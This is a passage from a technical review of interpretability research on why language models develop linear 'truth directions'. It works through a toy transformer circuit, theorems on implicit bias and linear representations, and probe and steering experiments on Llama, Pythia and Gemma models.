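In this example, most of the model's loss of confidence comes from the leftover "Paris", and the tie would exist without normalisation. If the false vector had been as short as the true one, "Rome" would still have fallen to 49.9%. Ravfogel and colleagues instead attribute the loss of confidence to normalisation, which shrinks the scores when the vector is long. Normalisation matters more when the α coefficients are larger than the β coefficients, because the leftover input coordinates then lengthen the vector without adding to any score. The trained toy model does have larger leftovers on its input coordinates than on its output coordinates.

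The example is also far from an ideal predictor. In the toy world, every attribute is equally likely after a false claim, so an ideal predictor would give "Rome" a probability of about 0.2%.

### Three gradient steps

Theorem 3 addresses how training could produce these blocks of W. The model in the theorem has no position vectors, starts from W = 0, and is trained for three gradient steps of size K/ρ. The first two steps use only the loss for predicting the first attribute from the first subject, and the third uses only the loss for predicting the second attribute.

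The first step stores the facts. "France" and "Paris" occur together in every true sequence about France, so the update to W adds u(Paris) to W's output for "France". In false sequences the attribute is independent of the subject, so these sequences spread their contributions over all attributes and change each entry by an amount of order 1/K.

In the second step normalisation starts to matter. At "France" the vector is now e(France) + u(Paris), and after normalisation only its direction counts. Lengthening the vector achieves nothing, so the gradient contains only the part of the desired change that is perpendicular to it:

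(1/‖v‖)(I − v vᵀ/‖v‖²) u(Paris) = (1/(2√2)) (u(Paris) − e(France)).

A model can increase the share of "Paris" either by raising Paris's output coordinate or by lowering France's input coordinate, and the gradient does both equally. The result is W e(France) ≈ 1.354 u(Paris) − 0.354 e(France). The paper prints the last coefficient as −1, but its gradient gives −0.354. The next step depends on the coefficient's sign, which is negative either way.

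In the third step, the model's input is "France, Paris, Italy" and it has to predict "Rome". Attention averages over all three tokens, so the vector still contains a "Paris" component from the first claim. This leftover takes up length that would otherwise go to "Rome". The weights for "France" have to keep producing "Paris", because the model needs that output when France is the subject. But in true sequences, the token "Paris" always accompanies the leftover. Training therefore makes W subtract u(Paris) whenever "Paris" is in the input, and cancel the leftover on France's input coordinate in the same way.

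This completes the circuit, which formed without comparing true and false claims. The subtraction first served to remove an old memory that interfered with a new prediction. When "Madrid" follows "France", W subtracts the wrong memory, leaving a mismatch.

The theorem gives the correct signs for the blocks, but their sizes are very uneven after three steps. For large K, the gradients give coefficients below 0.1 for α₂ and β₂ but above 1.5 for β₁. The difference in length between true and false claims would be small at this point, and further training would have to increase it.

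Ravfogel and colleagues also trained the toy model in the ordinary way, with 20 subjects and ρ = 0.8, and examined W during training. The memory block and the position terms appeared first, followed by the −e(x) and −u(y) blocks, and then the e(g⁻¹(y)) block. This order roughly matches the theorem, in which α₂ is also the smallest coefficient after three steps.

### Training every weight

The theorems assume fixed embeddings and fixed attention. In a second set of experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues trained all the weights of small attention-only transformers, including the embeddings. The main runs used one layer, 512 subjects, 512 attributes, 256-dimensional activations, and ρ = 0.99. During training, they fitted linear probes on balanced sets of true and false sequences.

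The models learned in two phases. Within the first 1,000 batches of 128 sequences, they memorised the facts and predicted the correct second attribute with a probability near 1, even after a false first claim. For thousands of batches after that, probes detected little linear separation between true and false sequences. At around 7,500 batches, truth became linearly separable quite abruptly, and at about the same time the models began to lower the probability of the memorised attribute in false sequences. By then they had seen about a million sequences, of which roughly 10,000 were false.

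The need to memorise the facts first accounts for the order of the two phases, but not for the long delay between them.

The trained models contained a similar circuit. The attention head roughly averaged the first subject and attribute. Along the direction of greatest variation, a subject's embedding was roughly the negative of its correct attribute's embedding, so the two largely cancelled in true pairs. Probes succeeded only after the normalisation step. Before it, they did no better than always guessing the more common class. This is good evidence that normalisation produces the truth direction in these models too, although learned attention could in principle have produced it another way.

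With frozen random embeddings, W had nearly the same block pattern as in the toy model. With trainable embeddings, the pattern partly disappeared because the embeddings can store some of the facts. These results also varied a lot between runs.

The table shows the range of final AUROC values for one-layer models at ρ = 0.99 when the number of facts varied from 512 to 4,096.

| Coordinates per activation | AUROC at the first attribute | AUROC at the second subject |
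|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.49–0.51 | 0.49–0.51 |
| 64 | 0.50–0.53 | 0.75–0.92 |
| 128 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.89–0.96 |
| 256 | 0.57–0.60 | 0.86–0.91 |

The smallest models never developed a truth direction. In the others, it was strong at the second subject but barely present at the first attribute, the token Theorem 2 is mainly about. This makes sense because the token after the first attribute is a random subject, and knowing whether the claim was true doesn't help predict it. Unlike learned attention, uniform attention forces the signal to appear there anyway.

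Deeper models could use a different method. In four of five three-layer runs, the model compared the subject and attribute at the attribute token in the first layer, then copied the result to the second subject in the second layer.

### Small transformers trained on sentences

Ravfogel and colleagues next used English sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple factual assertions about things like where people were born or which languages they speak. They made false versions by swapping in another attribute of the same kind, then paired the sentences so that both were true in 99% of pairs and both were false in the rest. They trained each transformer on a single relation, such as where someone works. These transformers had two attention heads, 256 coordinates per activation, and feedforward blocks, which the toy model lacks.

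The models again learned in two phases, first memorising the facts and then developing a linear truth encoding, and their predictions became less certain after false sentences. For the "works in" relation, true and false sentences were almost perfectly separable in the last hidden layer at the end of training. In the one-layer model, the probe's performance rose early, fell, and then rose again. Memorisation took about the same time in every run, but the point at which the models' confidence in the memorised answer began to fall varied.

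These runs show that the phenomenon also occurs with real sentences and a more standard architecture. They are weaker evidence for the mechanism, because feedforward blocks can compute interactions without normalisation, and the researchers report the time course of learning rather than the circuit. The data were also built so that true statements appear alongside other true statements, so the runs can't show that ordinary text would have the same effect. Each model saw only one relation, so the runs don't test transfer between topics, which Ravfogel and colleagues leave to future work.

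### A truth direction without any falsehoods

Ravfogel and colleagues found that, with uniform attention, the toy model developed a truth direction even when every claim in its training data was true (ρ = 1). It also lost confidence after false claims, though it had never seen one in training. We would not expect the direction to form in this case if truth directions form because they help predict which claims will be false.

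This follows from Theorem 3, in which false sequences contribute only negligible terms at each of the three steps, so removing them changes almost nothing. The model needs only true sequences to memorise the facts and to learn to clear away the old memory. Since the truth bit does not reduce the model's loss at ρ = 1, a truth direction can exist even when the model has no incentive to track truth.

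The result reverses when the model can learn where to attend. In the fully trained models, truth became linearly separable at every tested value of ρ from 0.5 to 0.999 (where only one sequence in a thousand is false), but not at ρ = 1.

Ravfogel and colleagues explain the failure at ρ = 1 by calculating how the first gradient step changes attention when the model is about to predict the second attribute. The update is about −β/2 for the first subject, close to zero for the first attribute, and +β/2 for the second subject, where β is the strength of the memorised association. The model learns to attend only to "Italy" and not to "France, Paris". The activation then contains no information about the first claim, so there is no mismatch to detect.

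The calculation is supposed to start from the finished circuit, but its assumptions don't quite fit that circuit. It assumes that after "France, Paris, Italy" the model splits its prediction equally between "Paris" and "Rome", but in the finished circuit "Paris" has already cancelled out. The assumption does fit a model that has memorised the facts but has not yet learned the subtraction.

This reading of the calculation suggests an explanation for the puzzle, though it goes beyond what the paper claims. A model can remove the unwanted leftover "Paris" in two ways. It can subtract the memory, which creates a truth direction as a side effect, or it can stop attending to the first claim, which doesn't create one. Uniform attention rules out the second option. When both options are available and every claim is true, ignoring the first claim is enough, and nothing then rewards the model for attending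 to it again.

A few false sequences change this, because checking the first claim then lowers the loss on the second, though only slightly at ρ = 0.999. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that their attention calculation doesn't explain why the direction appears when ρ is below 1, and nobody has derived the training path that produces it.

The timing offers some support for this account. In the analysis with fixed attention, the gradients that build the circuit come from true sequences and grow in proportion to ρ, so a higher ρ should make the direction form slightly sooner. In the fully trained models, the direction formed later at higher ρ. We would expect this if learning to use the first claim were the slow part, since using it helps less as ρ approaches 1.

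However, going from ρ = 1 to ρ = 0.999 both introduces false claims and makes them occur together. To isolate the effect of co-occurrence, one could keep the same share of false claims but draw the truth of each claim independently, so that the truth of the first would not help predict the truth of the second. If co-occurrence matters, a model with learned attention should not develop a truth direction on this data, but a model with uniform attention still should. The paper does not report this experiment.

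On the present evidence, co-occurrence explains why a model would keep comparing earlier claims with memorised facts when it could ignore those claims. It does not explain the cancellation, which needs only memorised facts and the pressure to clear away old ones, or why the result is linear. In the toy model, the linearity follows from the architecture, because normalisation converts any difference in length into a difference along a constant coordinate, whether or not that difference is related to truth.

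## Does gradient descent itself favour linear encodings?

In the toy model, truth becomes a direction because of a single step in the architecture. A more general explanation would be that gradient descent produces linear encodings of any concept that matters for prediction. The theorems behind this idea start from a result about linear classifiers.

### The widest margin

A linear classifier with its boundary through the origin scores an example x as w · x. After the examples of one class are multiplied by −1, a correct classifier gives every example a positive score. The exponential loss is the sum of exp(−w · x) over all examples. If some w classifies every example correctly, making it longer always lowers the loss, so gradient descent keeps lengthening w and never reaches a minimum. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that the direction of w still converges to that of the max-margin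 solution.

Suppose the examples are (1, 0) and (0, 3). Any w with two positive coordinates gets both right. Starting from (0, 0) with very small steps, gradient descent reaches w₁ = ln(1 + t) and w₂ = ln(1 + 9t)/3 after training time t. At first w moves along (1, 3), because the longer example has the larger gradient. But an example's influence shrinks exponentially as its score rises, so the updates begin to favour the example with the lower score, and the ratio of the two scores, w₁ and 3w₂, approaches 1. The direction therefore approaches (3, 1), which is the max-margin solution. Convergence is very slow. The ratio w₁/w₂ approaches 3, but it is only 2.0 at t = 100 and 2.6 at t = 1,000,000.

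This result identifies which boundary a probe finds in a fixed set of activations, but it doesn't explain why the activations would have the same truth direction in different contexts. To explain that, we would need to find a classification problem inside the language model's own training.

### A language made of binary concepts

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, found such a problem in a simplified model of language. In their model, m binary concepts, such as whether someone is royal and whether they are male or female, determine the next token. Each combination of values has its own token, so you can tell the value of every concept from the token. A context fixes some of the concepts and leaves the others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open, so either "king" or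 "queen" can follow.

The language model has a vector f(d) for each context d and a vector g(c) for each token c. In context d, it gives token c a probability proportional to exp(f(d) · g(c)). In a transformer, f(d) is the activation after the last layer, and the vectors g(c) make up the unembedding, the weights that turn that activation into token scores. A concept is linearly encoded in the unembedding if switching it on always shifts g in the same direction. For gender, this means that g("king") − g("queen") is parallel to g("man") − g("woman").

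Let Δ_c be the shift in g when we switch a concept on and hold the other concepts at the values in c. The softmax denominator cancels when we compare two tokens in the same context, which leaves

ln [p(token with concept on | d) / p(token with concept off | d)] = f(d) · Δ_c.

Theorem 3 of the paper assumes that these log-odds equal the same constant in every context that leaves the concept open, whatever the values of the other concepts. For each such context d, the inner product of Δ_c and f(d) is then the same for every c. The shifts Δ_c are therefore identical within the space spanned by these context vectors, and can differ only in directions perpendicular to it.

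The assumption holds if the concepts are independent, which they rarely are in real text. Jiang and colleagues also prove a weaker version, in which the shifts for a concept that depends directly on k others lie in a space of up to 2^k dimensions. They note that an earlier experiment found several directions for truthfulness rather than one. If truth depended directly on three binary concepts, such as topic, source and style, the theorem would allow up to eight dimensions.

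Theorem 3 also has a gap that the paper doesn't mention. If a concept is on exactly half the time, its log-odds are zero, so the theorem shows only that the shifts vanish within that space and gives the concept no direction there. The theorem also doesn't cover contexts that fix the concept, where the log-odds are infinite, although Jiang and colleagues use those contexts for their main argument.

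### The hidden classification problem

Their example has three concepts and therefore eight tokens. Suppose training uses only two contexts, one that fixes c₁ = 1 and one that fixes c₁ = 0, and both leave c₂ and c₃ open. Call their vectors w₁ and w₀, and let v = g(1, 1, 1) − g(0, 1, 1). A token with the wrong value of c₁ never follows either context, so training pushes both of these ratios towards zero:

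p(0, 1, 1 | c₁ = 1) / p(1, 1, 1 | c₁ = 1) = exp(−w₁ · v)

p(1, 1, 1 | c₁ = 0) / p(0, 1, 1 | c₁ = 0) = exp(w₀ · v).

Their sum is the exponential loss of a linear classifier v that should score w₁ as positive and w₀ as negative. There are four such shifts, one for each setting of c₂ and c₃, and each has to solve the same classification problem with the same two examples. If the context vectors stay fixed, gradient descent takes every shift to the same max-margin direction, so the cosine similarity between any two of them approaches 1 (Theorem 4). This is implicit bias in the strict sense, because many arrangements in which the shifts are not parallel would make the loss just as small.

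The reason is that every update to a shift is a combination of w₁ and w₀. Whatever else the shift contained at the start stays there, but its share of the total falls as the shift grows. Suppose w₁ and w₀ are perpendicular and have length 1, and the shifts start with length 1, perpendicular to both and to each other. The cosine between two shifts is then

2 ln²(1 + t) / (2 ln²(1 + t) + 1),

which is 0.92 at t = 10 and 0.99 at t = 1,000. (The example is not from the paper.) The theorem as printed requires only that w₁ and w₀ differ, which is slightly too weak. If w₀ = 2w₁, no v can score one as positive and the other as negative. Random vectors in many dimensions will almost never be in this position.

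Theorem 5 allows the context vectors to change too. In a simple case with two vectors u and v and the loss exp(−u · v), each gradient step adds ηLv to u and ηLu to v, where L is the current loss and η is the step size. This multiplies u + v by 1 + ηL and u − v by 1 − ηL, so the sum grows, the difference shrinks, and the two vectors end up pointing the same way. Similarly, the shift between contexts, w₁ − w₀, lines up with the shift between tokens. The proof assumes that all the vectors start perpendicular, which is approximately true of random vectors in many dimensions.

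### Simulations and LLaMA-2

Jiang and colleagues tested this on artificial data with three to seven concepts. They drew the dependencies between concepts at random, so the matched log-odds condition of Theorem 3 would generally not hold. They trained models with as many dimensions as concepts to predict all the concepts after some were hidden. The table shows the average cosine similarities.

| Concepts | Between token shifts | Between context shifts | Token shifts with context shifts |
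|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.982 | 0.980 |
| 4 | 0.975 | 0.971 | 0.973 |
| 5 | 0.988 | 0.981 | 0.984 |
| 6 | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.990 |
| 7 | 0.995 | 0.972 | 0.981 |

The result also held with some contexts or tokens left out, and with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. These models learned all the conditional probabilities together, so the simulations cover many more contexts than the two in the theorem.

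The evidence from LLaMA-2-7B is weaker. Jiang and colleagues took the average shift between sentences and their translations, for instance from French to Spanish, and compared it with the token shifts for 27 word-level concepts. The sentence shifts aligned more closely with matching concepts than with unrelated ones, as Theorem 5 predicts, but the cosine similarities were lower than in the simulations. Jiang and colleagues suggest that natural language is more complex and that an abstract concept may need more than one dimension.

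### Why truth falls outside these theorems

Theorems 4 and 5 cover a part of the training problem in which some tokens are impossible, but in real text most tokens are only unlikely. If the wrong token appeared 1% as often as the right one, the best value of w₁ · v would be ln 100, or about 4.6. The shift would stop growing once w₁ · v reached that value, so its random starting component would never become negligible. Different pairs of tokens could also have different best values. The theorems would then give only a tendency towards alignment.

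The proofs also apply only to the last layer. As Lee and colleagues point out, the formula exp(f(d) · g(c)) describes the activation immediately before the unembedding. But Ravfogel and colleagues found truth directions in Llama-3-8B's middle layers as well as its late ones.

The most serious problem is that the next token alone doesn't determine whether a statement is true. "Paris" completes a true statement after "The capital of France is" and a false one after "The capital of Spain is", but g("Paris") is the same vector in both cases. No pair of tokens differs only in truth, so the shift Δ_c that the theorems describe doesn't exist for truth.

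Truth does meet the condition when the model is about to give a verdict. If a prompt asks whether a statement is TRUE or FALSE, those two tokens differ in whether they call the statement true. The theorems would then favour a shared direction in the last layer for pairs such as "true" and "false" or "correct" and "incorrect". This is an inference from the theorems, and it doesn't explain why a probe can separate true statements from false ones when no verdict follows.

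*Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (Wang, 2026) reaches a similar limit by a different argument. It proves that if a model predicts tokens accurately, the distance between two token vectors reflects how different the tokens' usual contexts are. This could place "true" near "correct", but it can't give "Paris" one vector for its true uses and another for its false ones. For context activations, the paper proves that a linear probe will work well only if the evidence for the label is already close to linear in the activation, which is the property we are trying to explain in the case of truth.

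### Concepts that no single token reveals

A latent variable can influence the next token without being readable from it. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, study this case. They assume that hidden discrete variables z₁, …, z_ℓ generate both the context x and the next token y, and that x and y are related only through these variables. Under certain conditions, they prove that the final activation is approximately

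f(x) ≈ A [log p(z₁ | x); …; log p(z_ℓ | x)] + b,

where the brackets stack the log-probabilities of every value of every variable, A is a fixed matrix and b is a fixed vector. Each log-probability is a log-posterior, meaning the log of the probability of a value once the context is known.

Suppose one of the variables is T, which is 1 if the source is reliable and 0 if it isn't. It contributes a₁ log p(T = 1 | x) + a₀ log p(T = 0 | x) to the activation, where a₁ and a₀ are columns of A. If the text raises the probability that T = 1 from 1% to 99% and leaves the other variables' probabilities unchanged, the activation moves by 4.6(a₁ − a₀), whatever those other probabilities are. This would be a linear encoding of reliability that doesn't require a "reliable" token.

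Intermediate probabilities complicate this, because two log-probabilities generally trace a curve as the probability changes. If a₁ and a₀ are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between the shift from 1% to 50% and the shift from 50% to 99% is only 0.34. A probe trained on clear cases might then score uncertain ones inaccurately. Liu and colleagues don't discuss this case.

The theorem has three conditions:

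- The token vectors must be varied enough that differences between them span the whole activation space.
- The context must almost determine the hidden variables, so that their remaining entropy approaches zero.
- Seeing one token instead of another must make very little difference to the probabilities of the hidden variables, and this difference must shrink fast enough as the entropy approaches zero.

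The requirement that token vectors vary is mild, but the entropy condition is much harder for truth to meet. In the earlier example, where unreliable authors are right half the time, one correct claim raised the probability that the author is reliable to 89%, which leaves about half a bit of entropy. A long document might establish whether its author is reliable, but a single test sentence usually won't.

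The condition on individual tokens suits truth better, since "Paris" by itself is little evidence of whether a statement is true. It also means that this theorem and those of Jiang and colleagues apply to opposite kinds of concept. In their model, every concept can be inferred from a single token, so seeing one token instead of another changes the probabilities completely.

A calculation that is not from the paper shows how restrictive the theorem is. Suppose the only possible tokens are y₀ and y₁, and y₁ has probability 60% when T = 1 and 40% when T = 0. By the softmax formula, f(x) · (g(y₁) − g(y₀)) equals ln [p(y₁ | x) / p(y₀ | x)].

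| Probability that T = 1 | Log-odds of T | f(x) · (g(y₁) − g(y₀)) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 0.323 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.397 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 0.405 |

The log-odds of T keep rising, but the activation almost stops changing, because certainty about T can't raise the probability of y₁ above 60%. The activation here is much closer to linear in the probability of T than in its logarithm. The theorem's condition on individual tokens rules this example out in the limit, because it requires tokens to become less and less informative as contexts become more certain. An author's reliability probably has a modest but steady influence on the next token, and a variable like that would not meet the condition.

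The theorem makes it plausible that a model's final activation could linearly encode a hidden property of the text, but it doesn't show that truth is encoded this way. It also assumes an optimal predictor and doesn't address how training finds one, so it is a result about the training objective rather than about gradient descent.

### How much interaction survives training

The theorems so far give either a perfect linear encoding or no prediction. Yang and colleagues calculate how close a network gets. They train a two-layer linear network whose inputs and targets both depend on a binary concept and a binary context. As before, a is the concept's own part of the average activation and d is the interaction. With ν = ‖d‖²/‖a‖², the earlier formula for the abstraction score becomes

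α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν).

The inputs and targets have ratios of their own, νx and νy. Yang and colleagues assume that the parts are perpendicular and that the output weights are always at their best values for the current activations. Each part of the activations then grows independently. If λ is the squared size of one part, and λx and λy are the squared sizes of the same part in the inputs and targets, then

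dλ/dt = 2γ λ λx λy / (1 + γλ)²,

where 1/γ is the strength of a penalty on large output weights. Late in training γλ is large, and the right-hand side is close to 2λxλy/(γλ). The solution then grows in proportion to √(λxλy t). Dividing the interaction's size by the concept's gives a final ratio of √(νxνy), and so

α∞ = (1 − √(νxνy)) / (1 + √(νxνy)).

The table shows the results for νx = 1, where the interaction is as strong as the concept in the inputs. The last column gives the error of a probe trained in one context and tested in the other, calculated with the earlier formula and assuming that the concept's shift is four times the standard deviation of the probe's outputs.

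| νy | Length of the interaction relative to the concept, in the targets | α∞ | Probe error in the other context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 5% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 25% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |

The encoding is perfectly linear if either the inputs or the targets contain no interaction. In supervised learning, a researcher can easily arrange this by providing a separate label for each concept. Yang and colleagues note that next-token prediction does not guarantee it.

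### Starting weights, depth and nonlinearity

The same equation also describes how the score reaches its final value. Early in training, γλ is small, so each part grows exponentially at a rate of 2γλxλy. If νxνy is below 1, the concept part grows faster than the interaction part, and the score rises above its final value. Once the concept part is large, its growth slows and the interaction part catches up.

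Smaller starting weights give the concept a longer head start. Suppose νxνy = 0.25, which makes the final score 0.33, and both parts start at the same size. If γλ starts at 0.1, the paper's exact solution gives a score of 0.62 when the concept's γλ reaches 1. If γλ starts at one millionth, the score at that point is 0.9999. The time the network spends near a perfect score grows without limit as the starting weights shrink. A network could therefore look perfectly linear throughout a realistic training run even though theory predicts a much lower final score.

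Depth moves the final score towards that of the targets. With L hidden layers, the square root in the law becomes

νx^(1/(L+1)) νy^(L/(L+1)).

For νx = 1 and νy = 0.25, the last layer's score rises from 0.33 with one hidden layer to 0.48 with three, and approaches 0.60 as the number of layers grows. If the inputs had the weaker interaction instead, extra layers would lower the score.

Yang and colleagues found the predicted effects of depth and starting weights in small image networks trained to recognise coloured shapes. This agreement is more informative because the networks did not meet several of the theory's assumptions.

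In nonlinear networks, the result depends on the nonlinearity. Networks with a smooth S-shaped function roughly follow the linear law. With ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, the inputs matter more and the targets less. Even with no interaction in the targets, a two-layer ReLU network scores 1 only if νx is at most 1, and its score approaches −1 as the interaction increasingly dominates the inputs. This calculation assumes very wide networks in which concept and context are equally strong.

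Yang and colleagues also prove that applying either kind of nonlinearity to a wide layer can't increase the size of the abstraction score and usually shrinks it. They tested this on Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model from Google, using 18 translation concepts with 80 word pairs each. Replacing the nonlinearity in the last feedforward block with a linear function raised the score for all 18 concepts, from 0.207 to 0.242 on average. Average probe accuracy on unseen word pairs rose from 94.4% to 95.3%, although it fell slightly for French and Spanish. Gemma uses a different nonlinearity from those in the proof, so the experiment supports the conjecture that the result holds more widely.

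At baseline, probes were over 94% accurate although the average cosine was only about 0.2. The cosine score compares individual word pairs, whereas the theory compares class averages. Each pair can have a large component specific to it that averages out across many pairs, much like the fact-specific components in the truth toy model.

### What the law implies for truth

Yang and colleagues don't apply their theory to truth, but we can, using the toy world. Changing a false claim about France into a true one replaces "Madrid" with "Paris" in the input. For Spain, it replaces "Paris" with "Madrid". The two shifts are exactly opposite, so the score of the raw inputs is −1. A linear network can only amplify components that its inputs already have. These inputs have no truth component that is independent of the subject, so the network would never develop one.

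The result on nonlinearities implies that they usually move a score of −1 towards 0. Any score above −1 means that some component separates true from false in the same direction for both subjects, and later weights could then amplify that component.

The targets do little to encourage this. After a true first claim, an ideal predictor puts all its probability on "Rome" if the second subject is Italy, and on "Tokyo" if it is Japan. After a false one, it spreads its probability evenly over K attributes. Knowing whether the first claim was true is therefore useful in both contexts, but the shift from false to true raises the probability of "Rome" in one and "Tokyo" in the other. The two shifts are nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of −1/(K − 1), or about −0.002 for K = 512.

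On this analysis, tracking truth helps a model predict the next token, but next-token prediction does not directly favour a shared truth direction. That direction would have to come from how the model computes truth, as it does in the toy model.

### Structure that forms and then fades

*Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) shows that the length of training can matter as much as the data. It starts from a result called neural collapse. If every example has exactly one correct label and all labels are equally common, long training makes the classes equally distant, however similar their meanings are. Long contexts in real text almost never repeat, so each is usually followed by only one observed token. This is close to the conditions for neural collapse, yet language models still learn similarities of meaning.

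In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers on 800 inputs that each contained an identification number, a shade of red or blue, and a variant of one of four shapes. Each label combined the colour and shape, such as RED_CIRCLE, so the labels did not indicate that red circles and red squares share a colour. Even so, inputs that shared a colour or a shape had more similar activations early in training. Later this pattern weakened and the classes moved towards being equally far apart, especially in the larger models.

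The abstraction score can express this change, though the paper doesn't use it. In the ideal early pattern, the similarity between two classes is the number of attributes they share, so the shift from blue to red is the same for circles and squares, and the score is 1. If all classes are equally distant, the two shifts are perpendicular and the score is 0. The labels remain perfectly separable throughout.

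This seems to contradict Jiang and colleagues, who prove that the score approaches 1 in the limit of long training. The difference is probably in the contexts. In their model, many contexts fix one concept and leave others open, so tokens that share the concept follow the same context, whereas each context in the colour and shape data fixes every concept, so only one label can follow. Jiang and colleagues also describe an intermediate case, in which a model learns only from contexts about c₁ and c₂. The direction for c₂ is the same for both values of c₃ but not for both values of c₁, and separating the two concepts takes a wider range of contexts.

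Real text lies between these extremes. A large language model may never fit its training text closely enough to reach the late stage, and Zhao and colleagues found that structure can remain visible in earlier layers after it fades near the output. But if these small experiments are a good guide, a linear encoding could be a feature of incomplete training rather than the solution training would eventually reach.

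### When theory predicts a linear encoding

The table collects the conditions.

| Conditions | Predicted encoding | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The next token reveals the concept, some contexts rule out one of its values, and contexts vary in what they leave open | Linear in the last layer | Theorems of Jiang and colleagues for a subproblem, plus simulations |
| Either the inputs or the targets contain no interaction between concept and context | Linear | Law of Yang and colleagues, for linear networks |
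| Both contain an interaction, and νxνy is below 1 | Partial, but possibly near-perfect for a long time if the weights start small | The same law |
| νxνy is 1 or more | None if exactly 1, opposite directions if more | The same law |
| Context almost determines a hidden variable, and single tokens reveal very little about it | Approximately linear in log-posteriors in the last layer | Theorem of Liu and colleagues, for an ideal predictor |
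| Every combination of concepts has its own label, and training is long | Partial at first, then none | Neural collapse and the experiments of Zhao and colleagues |

Truth in plain statements doesn't clearly meet any of the conditions for a fully linear encoding. The truth toy model still develops a truth direction, but very little of it comes from implicit bias in the strict sense. Most of the circuit forms because it lowers the loss, and the linear readout comes from normalisation.

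With uniform attention, the architecture forces a truth direction to form even when every training claim is true, once the model has learned to clear its memory. The model adds up separate contributions from "France" and "Madrid", so any weights that make the memory cancel in every true pair must leave a remainder in a false one. This case therefore doesn't show that gradient descent itself favours linear encodings, although it looks like a better candidate because the training data don't constrain how the model treats "France, Madrid".

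Two steps do involve a choice between solutions. Gradient descent stores the fact about France partly by lowering France's own coordinate, although raising the score for "Paris" would have been enough. This later adds to the difference in length between true and false claims. When attention is learned and every claim is true, the model learns to ignore the first claim rather than subtract the old memory, so no truth direction forms.

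## Do pretrained models behave as the toy model predicts?

The toy model makes several predictions that researchers can check in language models trained on ordinary text:

- False sentences earlier in a text lower the model's confidence in true answers.
- The truth direction carries this effect, so pushing activations along it should restore confidence.
- The model memorises facts before it separates true statements from false ones.
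- Normalisation creates the separation.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested how false sentences, and pushing along the truth direction, affect Llama-3-8B. They studied the order of learning and the role of normalisation in Pythia-6.9B, because its developer, EleutherAI, has released copies saved throughout training. They did not expect either model to contain exactly the toy circuit.

### False sentences in the context

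The Llama-3-8B test used CounterFact sentences about the languages people speak. The model had to complete a true sentence after reading either several true sentences or several false ones made by swapping in a different language. Across 128 sets of sentences, reading two false sentences instead of two true ones raised the model's loss on the correct answer by 1.52, which corresponds to a probability about 4.55 times lower.

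The effect is in the predicted direction. Its size is harder to interpret because Ravfogel and colleagues don't describe a run without any preceding sentences. Some of the gap could come from true sentences raising the model's confidence rather than from false ones lowering it.

### Pushing along the truth direction

One experiment tested whether the truth direction mediates the model's loss of confidence after false sentences. It added 3(μ_T − μ_F) to every activation at layer 11, where μ_T and μ_F are the average activations of true and false sentences. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences, where it recovered some of the lost confidence.

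The push is large enough to move an average false activation to the average true one and then twice that distance beyond it. The paper describes no control with an equally large push in another direction. Such a control matters because, in LLaMA-2-13B, a direction taken from likely and unlikely text had moved the model's answers almost as far as the truth direction did.

The one-layer toy model doesn't predict that this push would work. In the worked example with "France, Paris, Italy", the difference between the average true and false activations after normalisation lies almost entirely along a position coordinate that the softmax does not use, so adding it would leave the relative probabilities of "Rome" and "Paris" unchanged. (This calculation extends the example and is not in the paper.) Llama-3-8B has about twenty more layers after layer 11, which could use the truth direction to adjust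 the prediction. If the result holds up under a proper control, it is evidence that later layers do use the direction, which the toy model leaves open.

### Other explanations of the context effect

A model could lose confidence after false sentences without tracking truth in general. It might learn from the context that this list pairs people with the wrong languages, and continue the pattern. Training would reward the same inference under the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, but the two explanations differ on how far the inference extends. A general truth signal should also respond to false sentences about chemistry, whereas a pattern learned from the list should have much less effect when the topic changes.

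Another possible explanation is simple repetition, since language models tend to give a higher probability to words they have just read. If many people in the dataset speak French, "French" will often appear in true contexts and also be the correct answer. False contexts would contain it less often, because the swap replaces it. The paper doesn't mention matching the contexts to prevent this.

The explanations also differ in which answers should gain the lost probability. The table lists these predictions, which are inferences from the mechanisms, not results.

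| Explanation | Answers that should gain probability | Effect of false sentences on another topic |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal tracking of a truth bit | All languages | Similar loss of confidence |
| Uncancelled memories, as in the toy model | The languages that the earlier people really speak | Weaker loss, since the leftover memories are not languages |
| Copying a pattern of errors | Wrong languages | Little or none |
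| Repetition | The languages named in the context | Little or none |
| General uncertainty after odd text | All languages | Similar loss |

The toy model's prediction is the most distinctive, because a false context need not contain the real languages of the people it mentions earlier. Ravfogel and colleagues report only the probability of the correct answer, so we can't tell from their results which of these explanations is correct.

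Odd text may make a model more uncertain in general, which needs a separate control. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) ran a version of this control in *Truth-value judgment in language models*. They gave Llama-2 and OLMo models a school science question, some premises and a proposed answer, then measured where the answer fell along a truth direction. One question was when New York has its shortest period of daylight, and its premises were that the city is in the northern hemisphere and that December is during winter there.

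In Llama-2-7B, one probe trained without premises gave answers an average probability of 0.78 when the premises supported them and 0.24 when the premises contradicted them. When the prompt called the same premises incorrect, the averages moved to 0.59 and 0.41. So the probe's direction responds to relevant content. But random characters in place of the premises changed the probability about as much as the real premises did, and unrelated premises changed it 90% as much. Training the probes with premises present roughly halved the effect of random characters relative to real premises.

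These results show that a shift along a truth direction does not by itself establish that a model has detected a falsehood. However, the experiment measured probe outputs rather than the model's next-token predictions, and it did not compare true unrelated premises with false ones, which is the comparison needed to test the truth co-occurrence hypothesis.

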